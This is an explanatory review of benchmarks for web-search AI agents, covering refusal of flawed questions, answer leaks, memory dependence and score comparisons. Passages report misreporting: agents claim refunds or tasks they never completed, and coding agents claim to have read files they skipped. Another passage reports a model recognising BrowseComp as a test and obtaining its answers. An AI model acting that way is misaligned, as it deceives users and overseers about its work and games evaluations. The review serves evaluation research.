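The agents could send up to eight queries to a search tool over a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and each query returned three documents. They had no browser and were not told they could decline to answer. A correct refusal had to identify the actual problem, although asking for the missing context or correcting a false premise also counted. A model judge sorted the other responses, mostly into *invented completions*, where the agent answered as if the question were sound. Runs that used all eight searches without giving an answer were a separate group.

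| Model | Correct refusals without search | Correct refusals with search | Invented completions with search | Exhausted budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 397B | 41.4% | 42.9% | 50.6% | 4.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.6% | 26.8% | 46.7% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.5% | 25.2% | 72.7% | 0.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 36.8% | 24.0% | 39.9% | 33.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31.6% | 17.0% | 35.1% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 34.4% | 16.2% | 26.1% | 54.8% |

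Nine of the ten models made fewer correct refusals with search than without it. Xie and colleagues take this as evidence that retrieved text can lead a model to answer a question it would otherwise have correctly refused. That seems right for GPT-5.4, which almost never ran out of searches but lost more than a third of the correct refusals it had made without search. For Qwen3.6 27B, the eight-search limit matters more. Its correct refusals and invented answers both roughly halved because over half its runs ended with neither an answer nor a refusal. Xie and colleagues didn't prompt the model for a final response after the eighth search. Doing so might have turned some of those runs into refusals and others into invented answers.

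GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 behaved much as they had in AgentHop. GPT-5.4, which had often stopped after one paper, nearly always gave an answer here. Kimi K2.5, which had tended to keep reading, used up its budget on 40% of the questions. GLM-5.1 changed more. It failed to answer only 8% of AgentHop's questions but ran out of searches on 50% of the questions here.

All ten models handled breaks best when they came at the end of a chain. Qwen3.5 397B correctly declined to answer 55% of questions with a break at the end, compared with about 30% of those with an earlier break. The models also did best with false premises, which a retrieved document can contradict, whereas no document can confirm in the same way that a fact is unknown.

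Missing context was by far the hardest cause, and models correctly refused only 1% to 12% of these questions. The scoring here is sometimes harsh, though. One question asks which criteria "we" had to meet when "we" adopted the euro instead of the pound. Without search, Qwen3.5 397B assumed that "we" meant the United Kingdom, pointed out that the premise was false, and then gave the criteria. This counted as an invented completion, although many users would probably have found the reply reasonable.

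When the models did decline, they gave the right reason 85% to 98% of the time. They seem to be better at explaining what is wrong with a question than at deciding to stop because of it.

### Searching past the evidence

To measure wasted search, Xie and colleagues looked for the first turn at which the agent had enough evidence to decline, either because a retrieved document exposed the problem or because the model stated it. If the evidence came from a document, they allowed the model one more turn to process it. They then counted any later searches and the text the model generated. They excluded exhausted runs from this measure.

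GPT-5.4 kept searching in 12% of the runs where it had enough evidence, generating an average of 704 more tokens. Kimi K2.5 kept searching in 58% of such runs, generating an average of 10,321 more. GPT-5.4's low rate is only partly a strength, because it often stopped searching to give an invented answer.

One question asks when the English scientist who composed the *Principia Mathematica* (Isaac Newton) released his first number-one pop hit. GPT-5.4's first search returned enough information to show that the question made no sense, but the agent continued for another 15,248 tokens. It eventually connected Newton with Olivia Newton-John and answered that "Magic" came out on May 23, 1980.

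The agent got the first hop right and gave a date for a real song, but it never reconsidered the question when the person it had found couldn't have had a pop hit.

The benchmark has errors. In a manual check, 80 of 89 questions were sound, and the judge agreed with a person on 75 of 86 responses. A more basic limit is that none of the questions has a valid answer, so the scores can't show whether a model that declines more often here would also decline questions it could answer.

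### Taking the route out of the question

*Demystifying Deep Search* (Song, Liu and colleagues, ICLR 2026) presents WebDetective, a benchmark that scores agents on both answering and declining to answer. Its 200 questions all have answers, but an agent that fails to find the evidence should say so.

WebDetective's questions also contain fewer hints than most multi-hop questions. One is just "Who is the father of Kane Cornes?" A question with more hints might spell out each hop in order, as in "Who is the husband of the stepmother of the brother of Kane Cornes?", or describe the man as a former footballer and radio presenter, which gives the agent conditions to match.

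That would normally be a one-hop question. Song and colleagues make it longer by removing the direct link from Kane Cornes to his father in a controlled copy of Wikipedia. They also hide each name on the remaining route until the agent has opened the page before it. The agent has to discover that Kane has a brother, Chad, that Chad's stepmother is Nicole Cornes, and that Nicole's husband is Graham Cornes. It then has to infer that Graham is Kane's father. The chain makes this likely but not certain, since half-brothers can have different fathers.

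To confirm that every hop is needed, Song and colleagues kept a question only if a test model failed to answer it from memory, answered it correctly when given the whole chain, and failed again whenever they removed one link. People then checked the remaining questions.

They score three abilities separately:

- **Finding enough evidence.** The agent succeeds if the pages it opened, together with facts the model can recall when asked about them separately, cover the chain. Another route also counts if a judge model can answer from the pages the agent visited.
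- **Combining it.** This score rewards an agent for using sufficient evidence to reach the right answer and penalises unsupported answers.
- **Declining.** This score rewards an agent for declining when it lacks evidence and penalises refusals when it has enough.

The last two are F1 scores. If *K* is the share of questions with enough evidence, the overall generation score is

*G* = *K* × (*F*_combine + *F*_decline) / 2

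Multiplying by *K* prevents an agent from earning a high score by declining everything. GPT-5, for example, scores 0.79 × (0.496 + 0.089) / 2, or about 0.23.

Song and colleagues tested 25 models, which could make up to 40 tool calls per question. These are the results for six:

| Model | Enough evidence | Combining score | Declining score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-Pro | 71.0% | 49.4 | 9.4 | 56.0% |
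| GPT-5 | 79.0% | 49.6 | 8.9 | 50.5% |
| Grok 4 | 74.0% | 56.2 | 37.6 | 50.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.0% | 48.5 | 28.6 | 44.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 72.5% | 24.2 | 6.6 | 21.5% |
| Doubao 1.6 Flash | 54.5% | 19.5 | 54.0 | 13.5% |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 answered the same number of questions correctly, but Grok 4 was much better at declining to answer. A user would do better with Grok 4 because fewer of its failures would be wrong answers. Qwen3 235B had enough evidence almost as often as either of them but answered fewer than half as many questions.

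The gap between having evidence and using it is somewhat smaller than it looks, because a model can get credit for having a fact that it recalls when asked directly but that never appeared on a page during the run. Still, GPT-5 had enough evidence for at least 28 questions in every hundred that it failed to answer correctly.

Song and colleagues suggest that current designs force a trade-off between combining evidence well and declining when appropriate, since no model scored high on both. That conclusion depends on their threshold for "high". Grok 4 had the best score of the 25 models for combining evidence, and its score for declining was only 2.4 points below the threshold. The models are also from 2025, so newer ones may already score high on both.

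The paper's own agent, EvidenceLoop, tries to improve on DeepSeek-R1 by adding a separate check before it answers. Several copies of the model explore in parallel and save evidence under numbered labels. The agent must then split its proposed answer into individual claims and link each to a label, and a verifier compares the claims with the sources. Correct answers rose by ten questions, from 20% to 25%, and the combining score rose from 15.6 to 23.8. The declining score fell from 18.8 to 18.0, even though the agent is supposed to decline when verification fails. The check helped the model use the evidence it had, but didn't make it better at recognising when evidence was missing.

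### Reporting success without it

When an agent issues a stop action, it is in effect claiming that the task is finished. For errands, software can compare that claim with what happened on the site, as *WebPageBench* (2026) does for browser agents. Gemini 3.8 Flash, running in Browser Use, reported finishing 99.3% of its tasks, but the logs showed success on only 71.1%. When an agent reports success almost every time, its user can't tell from those reports which results to check.

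The software around the model can also produce the opposite error. In OpenHands, another agent program, Gemini succeeded at 87 tasks but didn't report completion on 18 of them. *ClawBench* (2026), a test of everyday online tasks, has an example of each error. One agent declared success after sending a malformed request that changed nothing, and the strongest model worked through a long task but never pressed the final submit button.

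False reports are common outside browsers too. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied customer-service agents that edit a database. In airline and retail tasks, 45% and 47% of failed runs ended with the agent falsely claiming success, for example by reporting a refund it never issued. In telecom tasks, where a simulated user could check the result, the share was 3%. The tasks differ in other ways, so the check may not explain the whole difference.

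Model judges were poor at catching these claims. Given one true and one false report of success, even the best judge setup would have ranked the true one higher only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Advani found that confident closing language misled the judges. Judges that score multi-hop questions have an easier job because they receive the reference answer, which isn't available for a user's own question.

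An agent's answer can also look correct when the agent has skipped some of the reading. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 coding agents to review collections of files, then compared their reports with records of what they had opened. In two thirds of the runs, the agent skipped some of the files. In about four fifths of those runs, it didn't tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything. In runs where it made that claim, it missed planted defects almost twice as often as in runs where it opened every file.

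The same comparison would work for a browser agent, since its trajectory lists every page it opened. If an answer depends on two product pages and the agent visited only one, the answer is worth checking, however confident it sounds. It may still be correct, because the agent may have found the second fact in a search excerpt, as BrowserAgent did for Skin Yard and Ostava.

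## BrowseComp: what a rising score does and does not measure

When a company releases a new model, it often reports a single number, the model's BrowseComp score, for how well it does research on the web. BrowseComp is a set of questions about hard-to-find facts, which Li and colleagues used to test NestBrowse. OpenAI released it in April 2025, and the best scores have since risen from about half of the questions to more than nine in ten.

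### Questions written backwards

BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, each with a short answer. Wei, Sun and colleagues at OpenAI had people write the questions in reverse. According to Lee (2025), in *BrowseComp*, a writer started with a fact, then built a question from several of its characteristics, which gradually narrow the search.

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a later benchmark, quotes part of a typical question. The solver must name a learning institution described through dated events, including a three-day event in 2002 and a graduation ceremony in 2003. The question has the parallel-branching structure also found in K-BrowseComp.

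The question writer needed only a few pages about one institution, but the agent has to start from clues that a great many institutions could match. Searching for a three-day event in 2002 is unlikely to narrow them down much. Once the agent has the right candidate, it can check the clues fairly quickly.

The question writers also had to confirm that the models of the time failed to answer the questions. Lee lists GPT-4o with and without browsing, o1, and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research. Low scores for those models are weak evidence of how good they were, because the writers chose questions those models got wrong.

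The agent has to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. EvalScope's *BrowseComp* describes a model judge that scores only the final answer, so a lucky guess gets the same score as a correct answer found through a full search.

Weights & Biases' *OpenAI's new browsing benchmark* compares BrowseComp questions to programming contests, which are an incomplete but useful signal of ability. Few people ask for help identifying an unnamed school from the dates of its events, just as few programmers spend their days on contest problems.

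### From half to nine in ten

The scores for the two 2025 systems in the table come from a score tracker, Wizwand's *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp*. The Claude Opus 4.6 scores come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, and the GPT scores from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The Claude Mythos 5 scores come from R&D World (2026), which took them from Anthropic's documents. The score for Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, comes from its model card, Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*. Another tracker, LLM Reference's *BrowseComp*, lists the last two scores as reported by the models' developers, along with the settings for all three Chinese models.

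| System | Score | Setup |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 51.5% | Average of three attempts |
| ChatGPT agent | 68.9% | Average of three attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.7% | One agent, up to 10 million tokens |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.6% | Several agents under a coordinator |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | One agent |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 93.3% | Several agents |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% | Best result at any effort setting |
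| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | Best result at any effort setting |
| Kimi K3 | 91.2% | Condenses its history at 300,000 tokens |
| LongCat-2.5 | 91.9% | Up to 1,024 rounds |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 92.1% | Condenses its history at 200,000 tokens, up to 500 steps |

The models near 91% are too close to rank. With 1,266 questions, their scores have a margin of error of about 1.5 points either way, and GPT-6 Astra leads GPT-5.6 Sol by only about 14 questions, or 1.1 points. Taking each model's best result across effort settings also slightly favours lucky runs.

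### Tools and limits behind the number

Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 tools for searching, fetching pages, and writing programs that call the other tools. When the model's input reached 50,000 tokens, it summarised its history and continued from the summary. This technique, called *context compaction*, lets an agent keep working long after it would otherwise have filled its context window. The model could use up to 10 million tokens in total.

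Most questions needed far less than that, but Anthropic reports that raising the limit from one million to 10 million made a substantial difference on very hard ones. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained nothing from a higher limit. Raising the limit seems to help only if the model can make good use of its own summaries.

In the multi-agent version, a coordinator with no tools of its own divided the work among other copies of the model. This raised the score by nearly three points for Claude Opus 4.6 and by more than five for Claude Mythos 5. Comparing one company's single-agent score with another's multi-agent score would therefore be unfair, even though both are BrowseComp scores.

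Context compaction matters less for a model that can read more at once. Moonshot also tested Kimi K3 with a million tokens of input and no compaction. It scored 90.4%, according to LLM Reference, which is less than a percentage point below its score in the table.

The whole setup can change a model's score by much more than the gaps between companies' scores. *LiveBrowseComp* reports a test of 11 models on BrowseComp with the same three tools, a limit of 250 steps, 256,000 tokens of input and no compaction. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 61.4% in that test and 70.5% on a sample of the questions with Fetch-then-Explore, while its published score is 83.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 69.3% in the shared setup, while Anthropic reports 74.0% for one agent and 82.1% for several.

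The score also doesn't show how many tokens a model used to reach it. According to *Section 6*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Mythos Preview scored 86.9% with an average of 226,000 tokens per question. Claude Opus 4.6 used 1.11 million tokens and scored about three points lower. For someone paying for the searches, the fivefold reduction in tokens probably matters more than the three points.

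### Answers that leak onto the web

BrowseComp's questions have stayed the same since April 2025, but some web pages now discuss them or reveal their answers. An agent that searches for a question's wording may find one of these pages and be marked correct without following any of the clues.

Anthropic blocks such pages when it finds them and uses software to search the agents' records for what the company calls unintended solutions. In March 2026, an improved version of this software found three more cases among Claude Opus 4.6's single-agent runs. Anthropic marked them wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. Nine more cases lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 74.72% to 74.01%.

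Some cases involved more than an accidental search result. OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark* (2026) records that the model detected that it was being evaluated, identified BrowseComp as the test and obtained its answers. Blocking known pages is a weak defence against an agent that looks for the test itself instead of the fact in the question.

Agents can also leave traces for one another. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents*, a forum post about Anthropic's findings, quotes an agent that found earlier agents' searches for the question it was working on. Those agents had typed the searches into commercial websites, which saved them as pages. The pages didn't contain the evidence, but the agent could infer from them that others had worked on the same puzzle, and a search might reveal which candidates they had considered.

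The known cases are far too few to explain the rise in scores. Going from 51.5% to 91.5% takes about 500 more correct answers, and Anthropic's corrections removed only a handful. The models could also answer some of the affected questions without the leaks. In the multi-agent runs, the software flagged 11 cases for each model. When Anthropic removed the leaks and reran the questions, Claude Opus 4.6 still answered eight correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered five.

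However, these corrections cover only the cases the software detected, and the earlier version had missed all of them. Anthropic also re-checked only the best single-agent setup for each model. A company that doesn't look for such cases would presumably report a somewhat inflated score without knowing it.

### A fixed collection of documents

Researchers can keep leaked answers out by taking the agent off the live web. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) does this with a closed collection of 100,195 documents for 830 of the BrowseComp questions. Because every agent searches the same documents, researchers can also change the search engine while keeping everything else the same.

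The original questions came without sources, so the team had to find the evidence again:

1. OpenAI's o3 received each question with its answer and searched for pages that support every clue. It failed on 124 questions.
2. Software downloaded the pages. The team dropped another 137 questions because at least one page was unavailable or didn't exist.
3. Fourteen students checked the remaining 1,005 questions and marked the passages that justify each clue. They spent more than 400 hours on this, and 830 questions passed.
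4. GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler searches, and the results became distractors.

A question has an average of about six evidence documents and about 76 distractors. The students also labelled the *gold documents*, which contain the answer but don't have to state it explicitly. If the question is how many papers a researcher has published, a list of seven papers can count as a gold document.

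Chen and colleagues then compared BM25, an old search method that matches words, with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a language model that finds documents similar in meaning to the query.

| Model | Accuracy, BM25 | Accuracy, Qwen3 | Searches, BM25 | Searches, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 23.2 | 21.7 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 25.9 | 24.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 11.2 | 10.2 |
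| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3% | 36.8% | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 10.4 | 8.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% | 33.0% | 10.6 | 9.8 |

The better search engine raised GPT-5's accuracy by 14 points and more than doubled the accuracy of the four weaker agents, all with slightly fewer searches. The weaker agents may have gained more because they stopped searching sooner. An agent that searches 23 times can make up for some bad results by rewording its query, while one that stops after ten searches depends more on what the engine returns.

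On the live web, each company tends to use its own search engine, so a difference of a few points between two models could easily come from the search results. The order in the table is mostly the same with either engine, though, and GPT-5 and o3 are far ahead with both. The choice of search engine can't explain a lead that large, but it could explain all the gaps between the models near 91%.

The closed collection has its own biases. The 436 missing questions probably include many whose evidence is unusually hard to find. Each search also returns only the first 512 tokens of five documents, and for 13.5% of the questions, no gold document contains the answer in its first 512 tokens. Perhaps most importantly, every document was included because of one of the questions, while the open web has far more irrelevant pages. *CORE* (2026) uses a newer version that moves some of the questions to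 a general collection of 553 million web documents, about 5,500 times as many. It keeps only questions for which every hop has evidence there.

### What models already know

Even when a fixed collection keeps an answer out of the search results, the model may still remember it. *LiveBrowseComp* tests how much memory contributes by giving six models the BrowseComp questions without any tools. Each model got four attempts per question, and a question counted as answered if at least one attempt was right. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 20.4% of the questions, and MiniMax M2.5, the highest scorer, answered 44.5%.

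These numbers are higher with four attempts than they would be with one, but the questions are obscure enough that blind guessing should hardly ever succeed. *Section 6* reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 24.0% without tools and treats this as a sign that some of the test had got into its training data. *LiveBrowseComp* points out that this isn't the only explanation. A model that has read widely about universities may recognise the institution from its events without having seen the question.

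The researchers then deleted every evidence and gold document from the BrowseComp-Plus collection and let the agents search what was left. The average success rate over four attempts fell from 26.1% without search to 6.2% with it. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. The models could answer many of these questions correctly from memory but no longer did so after searching.

*LiveBrowseComp* interprets this as *intrinsic knowledge dependence*: agents mainly use the web to confirm what they already suspect, and make mistakes when it doesn't. The paper holds that a robust agent should keep a plausible answer when a search finds no support for it. That seems too strong, because an agent that suspects a certain university, searches for the three-day event, finds nothing and drops the idea is behaving sensibly. WebDetective would give it credit for declining to answer. The collection also still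 contained all the distractors, which the BrowseComp-Plus team had gathered because they look relevant.

The agents' queries are better evidence for the claim. For each query on BrowseComp-Plus, the researchers checked whether its main information had first appeared in a retrieved document or in the model's reasoning. For more than half of the queries, it had first appeared in the model's reasoning, and that share rose above 60% later in the runs. When a search returned supporting evidence, the agent mentioned it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

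When a question contains no names, an agent can reasonably start by proposing candidates from memory, as a human expert would. Ignoring the evidence it then finds is harder to defend. Agents in K-BrowseComp made a similar mistake when they settled on the wrong drama and then searched only for its songs.

### Questions about the last 90 days

LiveBrowseComp is designed to keep models from answering from memory. Each of its 335 questions depends on at least one fact from the 90 days before the benchmark was built. The facts come from six regularly updated databases of news events, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports matches and earthquakes. The benchmark excludes famous events, because models may learn about them quickly, and facts that might still change, such as a film's total earnings.

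One question starts with a software vulnerability from 2026 that affects a server interface. The agent has to find its severity score, then find an older vulnerability of the same type, in an email marketing tool, that scores 0.7 points higher. The answer is the year of the older vulnerability, 2020. A model might remember the older vulnerability, but it can't know that the question refers to it until it has looked up the 2026 score.

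For each question, three other people then tried to find the answer with web search, and the team discarded the question if any of them succeeded within 30 minutes. Reviewers also looked for older pages that would support the recent clues, and discarded the question if they found such pages for every recent clue.

Without tools, every model scored below 2%. These are the results with tools, as averages over four attempts:

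| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | 35.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | 28.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% | 27.9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 40.0% | 27.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.4% | 31.7% | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61.4% | 38.3% | 23.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.6% | 30.5% | 30.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 |
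| GLM-5.0 | 59.0% | 28.5% | 30.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | 13.8 |

*LiveBrowseComp* reports a fall in scores of 25 to 40 points, but DeepSeek V3.2 lost only about 14 and moved from last place to sixth. The paper concludes that rankings on older tests no longer reliably predict performance. This is true of the middle of the table, but the top three models are the same on both tests, and the rank correlation is still 0.74 (1 would mean an identical order).

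People found the two tests about equally hard. A separate group who had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the LiveBrowseComp ones. This is good evidence that the new questions aren't harder. An agent's lower score on LiveBrowseComp must come from something that affects agents and not people, and memory is the obvious candidate.

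But memory doesn't explain the size of each model's drop very well. MiniMax M2.5 knew roughly twice as many answers in advance as GLM-5.0, yet the two fell by nearly the same amount. Part of the drop may come from the databases behind the questions. A person can filter a list of vulnerabilities by date and score, while these agents could only search, fetch a page's text and run code. The researchers didn't test this.

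For a user, an answer the agent remembers and then confirms is as good as one it finds by searching, and often cheaper. Answering from memory is a problem only for someone who wants to know how the agent will do on last month's news or a company's private documents. LiveBrowseComp will also lose its advantage with time. Its facts were new in spring 2026, and models trained since then may already know some of them.

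### Searching without clicking

Most of the systems with high BrowseComp scores don't operate a browser. Claude Opus 4.6 searched, fetched pages and ran code. LongCat-2.5 couldn't press buttons on a page. It scored 91.9% with only two tools, one for searching and one that reads a page with a stated goal, much like NestBrowse's visit tool.

Companies test clicking separately. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 on WebArena, where it worked from screenshots and page structure and completed 68.0% of the tasks. OpenAI reports that between its last two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, scores rose from 65.7% to 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use test, and from 76.9% to 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find the right spot on a screen. The BrowseComp score rose by 1.1 points, so a model can evidently become much better at using a screen without gaining much on BrowseComp.

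Most BrowseComp questions may not require clicking. Chen and colleagues could turn the evidence for 830 of them into plain text, and NestBrowse, which can click and fill in forms, scored lower than the best version of a similar agent that can't. The score is a reasonable measure of searching and reading, which make up most of the work in a multi-hop question. A different test would be better for choosing an agent to fill in forms.

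### Harder questions in 13 languages

For *HyperBrowseComp*, released in October, Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues (2026) looked for questions that current models still can't answer. Native or highly proficient speakers wrote 423 questions in 13 languages. About 64% need something other than text, most often a video or a scanned document.

One German question begins with a YouTube video about an update to the driving game *ETS2*. The YouTuber points out that the game has the right speed-limit sign on a certain pole but the wrong kind of pavement. The agent has to find the real street and notice a bank a few metres back on the left. It then has to use the bank's remuneration report for 2010 to find which of the bank's continuing operations had the second-highest operating profit. The answer is "Wealth Management & Swiss Bank". The bank is an ordinary bridge entity, but the agent has to identify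 it from a video and a map.

To limit the role of memory, Aji and colleagues gave an initial set of 500 questions to seven models without internet access. They removed the 54 that at least two models answered correctly, and another 23 that only one model answered correctly but whose answers would have been hard to guess.

The team then tested five models on the remaining questions, each with its own provider's search tools. They also tested three of the models with Exa, an outside search service.

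| Model | Provider's own search | Exa |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31.7% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.5% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 15.8% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11.6% | – |

GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 90.4% on BrowseComp, answered fewer than one in five of these questions with OpenAI's search. The difference in difficulty is smaller than these scores suggest, because agents in the Exa and built-in setups could take at most 25 research steps. The question writers also aimed for low scores, as BrowseComp's did in 2025, and made their questions harder after discussing where current models were weak. The test did not include the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra.

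Changing the search tool also changed which model came first. With each provider's own search, Gemini 3.7 Flash was more than 12 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, which came last of the three models tested both ways. With Exa, GPT-5.6 Sol came first, more than four points ahead of Gemini 3.7 Flash. Aji and colleagues suggest that Gemini is closely adapted to Google's search and to YouTube. That would help someone using Gemini as Google sells it, but it makes the models' research ability hard to compare.

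Another setup, OWL, gave Gemini 3.7 Flash a team of agents and a browser that works from screenshots, but it scored only 17.7%. In 93 of the 423 runs, the software failed before reaching an answer, mostly because a step took too long. Even among the completed runs, accuracy was only 22.7%. OWL relied mainly on a different search engine, DuckDuckGo, so this isn't a fair test of whether a visual browser helps. But it does show that adding a browser can introduce enough new failures to cancel any benefit.

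People struggled as well. Native speakers of Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese tried ten questions each in their own language, with web search but no language model, and could give up after an hour. They answered 15 of the 30 correctly, and Gemini 3.7 Flash answered 13. In Indonesian, people got six right and Gemini got three, while in Vietnamese people got six and Gemini got seven. Only eight questions were answered correctly by both people and Gemini, and 20 by at least one of them, so a question that is hard for a person is not reliably hard for an agent.
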